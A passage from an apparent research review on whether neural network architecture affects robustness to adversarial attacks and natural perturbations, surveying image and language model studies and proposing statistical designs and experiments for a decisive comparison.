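*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) trained 49 architectures on ImageNet for 100 epochs with the same light augmentation. It used the AdamW optimiser for transformers and MLP-Mixers (which mix information between image patches without attention or ordinary convolution) and SGD for convolutional networks. Without adversarial training, transformers resisted attacks best, and convolutional networks did best on natural changes and on differences in how software decodes and resizes images.

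Tang and colleagues report many reversals within these broad results. Swin was more robust than ViT to natural changes but less robust to attacks. ViT was more robust than ResNet under AutoAttack but less robust under the fast gradient sign method. Under projected gradient descent, DeiT was more robust than ResNeXt, a convolutional network, at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255. EfficientNets, which are convolutional, became more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks as they grew but less robust to ℓ∞ attacks. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because larger EfficientNets take larger images. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) similarly found that one model's advantage over another under natural shifts could disappear when the shift became only slightly stronger.

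These reversals are consistent with an interaction between architecture and perturbation, but the shared training recipe suited some architectures better than others. ViT-B/16 reached only 66.7% ordinary accuracy with it, compared with 75.1% under a recipe designed for transformers. On corrupted images, where higher scores are better, it scored 30.0 with the shared recipe and 41.5 with its own. ResNet-50 scored 41.4 with the shared recipe, so the convolutional network's 11-point lead disappears when the transformer uses its own recipe.

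Pre-training on a larger version of ImageNet reversed the order, raising ViT-B/16's score on corrupted images to 50.2 but ResNet-50's only to 42.7. A survey's ranking of the two architectures would therefore depend on how much data the models were trained on, with the convolutional network first when they were trained on little.

The extra pre-training data that improved one kind of robustness also made both types of model less robust to the worst of several attacks. If the common dimension that Djolonga and colleagues found mainly reflects the amount of training data, it may not extend to adversarial attacks.

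Tang and colleagues found that adversarial training made convolutional networks more robust to attacks but less robust to corrupted images, while it made ViT and MLP-Mixer more robust to both. It lowered ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy from 76.3% to 57.8%, but ViT-B/16's only from 66.6% to 60.1%. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), a survey of 55 ImageNet models, also found that adversarial training worked especially well on transformers. But it reports an inherent trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within each architecture, which does not fit Tang and colleagues' ViT results. Their ViT may have improved on both because its low starting accuracy left more room for any extra training signal to help.

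Tang and colleagues also sampled 600 networks of varying size from three adjustable designs. Larger networks were usually more robust to both attacks and natural changes, but in MobileNetV3, a lightweight design, size did not improve robustness to attacks. Size alone also doesn't explain the differences between architectures. A wide ResNet and a RepVGG, both convolutional, had almost the same number of parameters and the same ordinary accuracy, but scored 36.6 and 23.7 under the same weak attack.

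### Competence and consistency in language models

Surveys of language models mostly use harmless rewordings rather than attacks. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that robustness to such changes depends mainly on how well a model can do the task. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, with tasks ranging from judging the tone of film reviews to graduate-level science. They tested each question in 24 versions, varying the wording, worked examples, random extra characters or the randomness of the model's output. A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed, whether or not they were correct.

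Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, average performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On film reviews, where every model was 95% to 97% accurate, the models were fully consistent on 81% to 94% of the questions.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared this with a random baseline in which each of the 24 answers is an independent draw. A model with 95.5% accuracy would then get all 24 right only 33% of the time (0.955²⁴). Beating this baseline proves little, because some questions are easier than others. A model that always got the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong would be perfectly consistent at any level of accuracy.

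The 92.4% also combines differences between tasks with differences between models. Much of it comes from the tasks, and the two easiest tasks have only two possible answers, which makes agreement more likely. Testing whether some models are more robust than others requires comparing models with similar accuracy on the same task. On a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed in accuracy by one point, but they were consistent on 78% and 56% of the questions. That 22-point gap is large, and it remains after accounting for competence. In a separate benchmark on reading tables, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored 43% and had robustness scores of 56% and 57%.

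*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions from eight benchmarks with typos, extra spaces, added context, paraphrases and similar changes, nearly all of which left the correct answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by as much as 21% on average, and a single type of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

They also divided the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

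Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item comes from questions that are consistently easy or hard for the model, while V_prompt comes from questions the model gets right in some versions and wrong in others. Suppose a model always gets 70% of the questions right, always gets 10% wrong, and gets the other 20% right half the time. Its accuracy is 80%, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The unstable questions contribute 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 31% of the total.

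Romanou and colleagues found that this share was as high as half for some models. They ran each version of a question only once, so any randomness in a model's answers counts as sensitivity to the prompt, and the true share may be lower.

This finding is compatible with the claim that robustness follows competence, because the share is relative to a total variance that shrinks as accuracy rises. A model that always gets the same 96% of the questions right, and gets the other 4% right half the time, has an accuracy of 98% and is consistent on at least 96% of the questions. Yet its V_prompt is 0.01 out of a total variance of 0.0196, or 51%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would rate this model very robust, while Romanou and colleagues would rate it very brittle.

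The size of the accuracy losses is a better test. For each group of changes, the table gives the largest loss in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Padding means extra characters around the prompt, such as spaces, quotation marks or line breaks.

| | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
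| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A model's accuracy on unaltered questions doesn't fully explain how much it lost. GPT-5 was more accurate on those questions than the open-weight models, but it lost 5.1 points on average, while Llama 3.3 70B lost 4.2. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it less stable. Size doesn't reliably predict the loss either, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen lost more on average than a 4-billion-parameter version, mostly because of padding.

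The ranking of the models also depends on the perturbation. GPT-5 lost the least from padding and the most from paraphrases, while the smaller Llama lost the most from padding and nothing from paraphrases. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that such rewording may make questions easier for some models by standardising the language.

Every model in the table whose architecture is public is a transformer, so these reversals can't show an effect of architecture. Both surveys also used changes that were not chosen to make a particular model fail. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues leave open whether competence predicts robustness to adversarial attacks. The image surveys give some reason to doubt that it does, since on CIFAR-10 a model's ordinary accuracy poorly predicted its robust accuracy on shifted images.

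## What a decisive comparison would need

Surveys cover many models but don't separate the effect of architecture from the effects of data and training recipe. Matched comparisons do, but only for a handful of models and usually one kind of attack. A decisive experiment would have to cover many models and separate these effects, and the researchers would have to say beforehand which results would count against each of the three claims.

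### A test for each claim

To measure generality, researchers could train one network normally, one against perturbation A and one against perturbation B, then attack all three with B. If R₀, R_A and R_B are their robust accuracies, then

carry-over from A to B = (R_A − R₀) / (R_B − R₀)

A carry-over of 1 means that training on A protects against B as well as training on B does. A carry-over of zero or less counts against generality for that pair. In Rowe and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the carry-over from ℓ∞ training to rotations and shifts was (18.5 − 25.9) / (82.0 − 25.9), or −0.13, so robustness does not carry over between every pair. The open questions are which pairs have a high carry-over and whether they are the same in every architecture.

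If the robustness ranking of architectures reversed when results were averaged over training recipes and runs, and other researchers could reproduce the reversal, that would refute the claim that the ranking is stable. A narrower gap between architectures would not refute it, because their order would stay the same.

The claim of a common cause is harder to refute, because someone can always propose another cause, so researchers can only test a specific one. To test whether fine detail is the common cause, they could extend the filtering test suggested for jammed images to every architecture and attack, with an equally severe filter of another kind as a control. If removing fine detail protected convolutional networks from ℓ∞ attacks but did not protect transformers, fine detail would not be the common cause.

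### Changing gaps and reversed rankings

Here are two invented sets of results, in percent robust accuracy.

| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gap: convolutional network | 50 | 30 |
| Constant gap: transformer | 40 | 20 |
| Reversal: convolutional network | 50 | 20 |
| Reversal: transformer | 40 | 30 |

In the upper pair, the convolutional network leads by 10 points under both A and B, so the interaction is zero. In the lower pair, it leads by 10 points under A but trails by 10 under B, so the ranking reverses and the interaction is (50 − 40) − (20 − 30) = 20 points.

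Accuracy can also be compared in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy as a proportion. The gap that was constant in percentage points becomes 0.41 under A and 0.54 under B, so an interaction appears on this scale. The reversal remains, with the convolutional network ahead by 0.41 under A and behind by 0.54 under B. Any rescaling that keeps larger numbers larger would preserve the reversal, because it can't change which of two accuracies is higher.

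Psychologists have known this since a 1978 paper by Geoffrey Loftus but often ignore it. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) examined 66 significant two-by-two interactions from one year of a psychology journal and classified only four as true crossovers. They also point out that if everyone eventually forgets nearly everything, an interaction is bound to occur, because people who start with higher scores must lose more. Robust accuracy behaves the same way, since a large enough perturbation reduces every model's accuracy to zero and closes any earlier gap.

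Averages can also mislead. *Buy three but get only two* shows that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design (two average differences and an interaction) is always ambiguous. In the reversal example, the smallest effect is the average difference between the architectures. Both average 35%, but the transformer is slightly ahead in log-odds. Researchers should report results on at least two scales, as *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends for drug combinations when the right scale is uncertain.

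A reversal is sure to survive rescaling only if both architectures' scores are rescaled in the same way. Many robustness papers instead divide each model's accuracy under attack by its own accuracy on unaltered inputs. If the convolutional network had scored 80% on unaltered inputs and the transformer 60%, they would keep 62.5% and 66.7% of that accuracy under A, and 25% and 50% under B. The transformer would then lead under both, so the reversal would disappear.

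### Crossing architectures with recipes

For images, the full design could use three networks with the same layout and patches, one mixing information by convolution, one by self-attention and one by a state space layer. Singh and colleagues have already built the first two. Researchers would develop a training recipe for each architecture, using the same number of tuning trials, then train every architecture with every recipe. Five runs of each combination, with different random starts, would make 45 networks. All of them should use the same activation function, because GELU improved ResNet-50's score by nine points, and augmentation should count as part of the recipe.

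The analysis would model accuracy, in log-odds, as a sum of effects for architecture, training recipe and perturbation, plus their interactions. An interaction between architecture and perturbation that stays the same under every recipe is good evidence that architecture matters. If the interaction changes with the recipe, it depends on the combination of architecture and recipe. Such a dependence may explain why ViT-S's large lead against ℓ2 attacks disappeared under Singh and colleagues' longer recipe.

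With one recipe and two architectures, the test uses each training run's accuracy under A minus its accuracy under B. In the reversal example, this difference averages 30 points for the convolutional networks and 10 for the transformers, and a t-test on the runs' differences shows whether the 20-point interaction could be due to chance. If the differences varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, five runs of each architecture would give the interaction a standard error of 3·√(2/5), or 1.9 points. That is small enough to detect a 20-point interaction clearly, but too large to distinguish a 3-point one from noise. Claiming a reversal also requires showing that the gap between architectures differs from zero under both A and B, with opposite signs.

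Testing more images makes the estimate for one network more precise, but it doesn't show how another training run would have turned out, so it can't replace training more networks.

### Size, compute or ordinary accuracy

Researchers can match models on size, training compute or ordinary accuracy, and the choice can change the result. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid language model trained to be as comparable as possible to Olmo 3, a transformer with about the same 7 billion parameters. The hybrid reached the transformer's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, after 49% fewer training tokens. If robustness depends on competence, matching the two on training data favours the hybrid, because it is the more capable model at that point. Matching them on MMLU accuracy instead favours the transformer if robustness depends on the amount of training,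 since the hybrid has then seen only about half as much text.

The length of training can matter just as much. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compares 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same data. After 1.1 trillion tokens, the transformer scored 46.3% on MMLU and Mamba-2 scored 29.2%. Guessing gives 25%, so an attack could hardly have lowered Mamba-2's score, whether or not the model was robust. In a separate run on 3.5 trillion tokens, the transformer scored 50.1% and Mamba-2 scored 48.7%.

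Matching a diffusion language model to an ordinary left-to-right model by compute gives a very different comparison from matching them by quality. Wang, He and colleagues found in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) that diffusion models need 3 to 18 times as much compute to predict text equally well, depending on the design and on how the predictions are scored. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that when models train repeatedly on a fixed supply of text, left-to-right models lead at first but diffusion models overtake them with enough compute.

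Someone with a fixed budget needs a comparison at equal compute, while a comparison at equal ordinary accuracy shows whether architecture affects robustness apart from its effect on ordinary accuracy. It is best to save each model at several points in training and plot its robust accuracy against its ordinary accuracy. If one architecture's curve lies above the other's throughout, that architecture is more robust at every level of ordinary accuracy they share. If the curves cross, which architecture is more robust depends on the level of ordinary accuracy.

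### Equally good attacks

Gradient masking occurs when perturbations within the allowed size would cause errors, but a model's gradients don't lead the attack to them. Suppose two architectures both have a true robust accuracy of 30%, and an attack finds 95% of the failures in one but only 80% in the other. Their measured accuracies will be 33.5% and 44%, a 10.5-point gap caused entirely by the attack's uneven success.

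If a gradient-free attack beats gradient-based ones, that is a warning sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues saw this in the model whose accuracy eventually fell to 7.4%, where the gradient-free Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient-based attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) combines this sign with two others to screen models before scoring them, and reports that it detected masking in 92% of flagged configurations. But it leaves calibrating one of the three signs for vision transformers and language models to future work, so the screening might suit some architectures better than others.

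Researchers should attack each architecture with both a standard attack and one adapted to it, and count the model as failing on an input if either succeeds. They need both because an adapted attack isn't always stronger. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a defence that applies random shifts. In most comparisons, an attack that averaged its gradients over many shifts lowered the detection score by 5 to 10 points more than a standard attack, but it was slightly weaker on one of the three datasets.

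Equal effort should mean allowing the same number of gradient calculations and tuning trials for each architecture, preferably with different people designing each attack. Using the same number of steps isn't enough, because one architecture may need more steps than another before its accuracy stops falling. Plotting accuracy against attack effort would show whether it has stopped falling for both architectures.

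The attacks also need to cover several threat models. *Auto-ART* found a worst-case gap of 23.5 points that testing under a single ℓ-norm limit had missed.

### Floors, ceilings and readiness to change

An attack too weak to harm any model makes every model look equally robust. This ceiling effect is the opposite of Pythia's floor effect in the hidden-state experiments. Researchers can avoid both by using pilot models to choose perturbation sizes that leave accuracy between 20% and 80%. They should fix these sizes before the main experiment, because Kang and colleagues showed that choosing attack strengths afterwards can change the result.

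Including edits that change the meaning of an input creates another problem, because a model that tends to keep its answer will do well on edits that preserve meaning but badly on those that change it.

Suppose two models each compute a score for the evidence that an edit has changed the meaning, and change their answer when the score passes a cut-off. In both models, the scores are normally distributed and average 1.5 standard deviations higher for meaning-altering edits. The first model's cut-off is set so that it keeps its answer on 90% of meaning-preserving edits, and it then changes its answer on 59% of meaning-altering ones. The second model has a lower cut-off, so it keeps its answer on only 80% of meaning-preserving edits but changes it on 74% of meaning-altering ones. The first model does better on meaning-preserving edits and the second on meaning-altering edits, although both distinguish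 the two kinds equally well.

No rescaling would reveal this, so researchers would have to vary the cut-off, for instance by changing how confident a model must be before it rejects an input as nonsense. They would then have to compare architectures at the same rate of false alarms.

### The same factors in every family

Factor analysis tests whether a few underlying traits can explain how models score on many perturbations. With one trait, model i's score under perturbation j is

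xᵢⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼ·fᵢ + uᵢⱼ

Here fᵢ is the model's general robustness, λⱼ (the loading) is how strongly the score on perturbation j depends on it, τⱼ (the intercept) is the score of a model with average robustness, and uᵢⱼ is the remainder. If one factor is enough, the remainders for different perturbations are uncorrelated. If the remainders for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks are correlated, these attacks share something else, and the analysis needs a second factor.

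Pooling architectures can create a factor that exists in none of them. Suppose convolutional networks score about 30% under both A and B, and transformers about 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points and no correlation within each family. If the two families are equally large, the pooled correlation is 0.90, even though among transformers the score under A doesn't help predict the score under B. The single component that Djolonga and colleagues found avoids this problem only because all their models were convolutional.

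Social scientists have the same difficulty when they compare questionnaire scores between countries. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* describes three levels of measurement invariance, each stricter than the last. Configural invariance requires the same items to measure the same factors in every group. According to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, the groups' scores are not comparable at all if this fails. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that one more unit of the trait changes the answer to an item by the same amount in every group. Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well.

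If scalar invariance fails for robustness, architecture and perturbation interact. Transformers might, for example, do worse against patches than convolutional networks with the same general robustness. Configural failure would be more serious, because "general robustness" would then be a different trait in each family. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* reported an average correlation for each type of architecture, but two families can have the same average and quite different loadings.

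### When structural and predictive tests disagree

Factor analysis can suggest one trait when a prediction test suggests several. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) showed this using 12 language-model benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work, and the 96 model configurations on a public leaderboard that had scores on all 12. The study tested ability, but its method would also work for robustness.

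The structural test counted the factors that explained more variation than expected by chance. Zhu kept a factor only if its eigenvalue, which measures how much variation it explains, exceeded the 95th percentile from random data of the same shape. Only one factor passed, so the four work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

For the predictive test, Zhu hid one work benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A single average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation, while three factors explained 81%. The 95% interval for the improvement in squared error excluded zero. The three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better on average, which suggests that a single index leaves out some information about the whole collection.

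The two tests give different results because a second factor has to explain a lot of shared variation to stand out from chance in 96 models, while a small but consistent gain in prediction is easier to detect. A weakness of the predictive result is that it held for linear methods but reversed for methods based on decision trees, although the trees predicted less accurately.

A robustness survey could run both tests with perturbations in place of benchmarks. It should hold out whole groups of perturbations, because ℓ2 scores would make ℓ1 scores too easy to predict. Zhu mentions this stricter version for the work benchmarks but does not run it. The survey could also fit the factors on convolutional networks and transformers, then predict scores for state space models. If the predictions worked for new transformers but failed for state space models, the factors would not carry over between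 families.

It would also need to correct for each model's release date. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Adversarial training has also improved over time, so in a survey that mixed older convolutional networks with newer transformers, that progress could look like a general trait or an effect of architecture. When Kearns (2026) similarly corrected for model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

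### Models that already exist

A well-funded group could train 45 image networks but not 45 large language models, so researchers comparing language models will mostly have to use existing ones. The table lists the closest matches.

| Models | What they share | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, 7 billion parameters | Most pre-training data and settings | Size of attention heads, later training stages |
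| NVIDIA's transformer, Mamba-2 and hybrid, 8 billion | Data and optimiser settings | Normalisation, position encoding, activation function |
| 72 transformers, recurrent models and hybrids, 340 million and 1.3 billion | Data and optimiser at each size | Little apart from the layers |
| Left-to-right and diffusion pair | Data, training steps and hardware | How the models generate text |

Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid are the best large pair. Olmo Hybrid replaces three-quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a fixed-size state as Mamba does. Merrill and colleagues also applied Olmo 3's instruction training to the hybrid, so both models can follow instructions, unlike Mamba and Pythia. But they changed the batch size and data in the later stages of training, so the models are more closely matched at the end of pre-training than in their final form.

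In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) gave both Olmo models the same text and compared their prediction errors on every token. The hybrid's advantage was about 60% larger on content words than on function words such as "of", and almost vanished on long repeated phrases. Two models that are equally good on average may therefore differ on the particular words an attack changes. The same method could measure robustness by comparing how much each model's error on a token rises when someone alters the earlier text.

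NVIDIA's set is the only one of this size with a pure state space model. Waleffe and colleagues announced weights for Mamba-2 and the hybrid but not for the transformer, though Li and Merrill have since tested all three. Li and Merrill preferred the Olmo pair because of the differences in the table. Each model in both sets was trained only once, so a comparison could not distinguish an effect of architecture from random variation between training runs.

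Neither set includes the instruction-tuned pure state space model that the hidden-state experiments lacked. Diffusion models are even less ready for such a comparison. In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) trained the pair in the table on only 50 million tokens of simple stories. The left-to-right model had begun to overfit by step 14,000, while the diffusion model was still improving at step 20,000, so even this pair is matched in compute but not in how fully each model had learned.

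The roughly 1,700 models in the study of compute by Wang, He and colleagues would suit this comparison much better, because they have up to 2.1 billion parameters and were trained on the same text. But the study's diffusion models are also transformers, so attacking them would test the effect of the training objective and the order of generation rather than of self-attention.

### A smaller experiment

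Testing the 72 models in the table would give the most information for the least money. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained them for *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, using six kinds of recurrent layer. Each kind comes in a pure version and in hybrids with one attention layer for every 24, 12, 6 or 3 recurrent ones, and a full transformer is included for comparison. Researchers could measure how robustness changes as the share of attention layers rises in small steps from zero to 25%, instead of comparing two architectures that differ in many ways.

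They could fine-tune the 1.3-billion-parameter versions to classify film reviews, a task easy enough to avoid floor effects. Three runs of each of the 31 models would make 93. The reviews would then undergo four changes. Misspellings preserve the meaning, and an added "not" reverses it. The other two changes insert ten irrelevant tokens after the review, chosen separately for each model with the same search budget. One insert aims to overwrite the hidden state, and the other aims to capture attention. (The pure versions have no attention to capture, so the second insert would apply only to the hybrids and the transformer.)

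The comparison needs a control in which a neutral insert of the same length replaces the attack. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that models with more attention layers are better at recalling earlier text, so models with few such layers might fail to recall the review even without an attack.

If architecture determines which attacks succeed, more attention should help against the first insert and hurt against the second, so the ranking of the hybrids should reverse. If the same hybrids did best under all four changes, that would support a stable ranking. If the share of attention made no difference, the mechanism would matter much less than the targeted attacks suggest. The six kinds of recurrent layer serve as partial replications. If chance alone determined the direction in each, all six would show the predicted reversal at most one time in 64.

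The experiment includes no convolutional networks, and its models are small. It pre-trains each model once and repeats only the fine-tuning. Adding a version of every run with adversarial training on misspellings would bring the total to 186 runs and show whether the share of attention affects how much robustness carries over from misspellings to the other changes.
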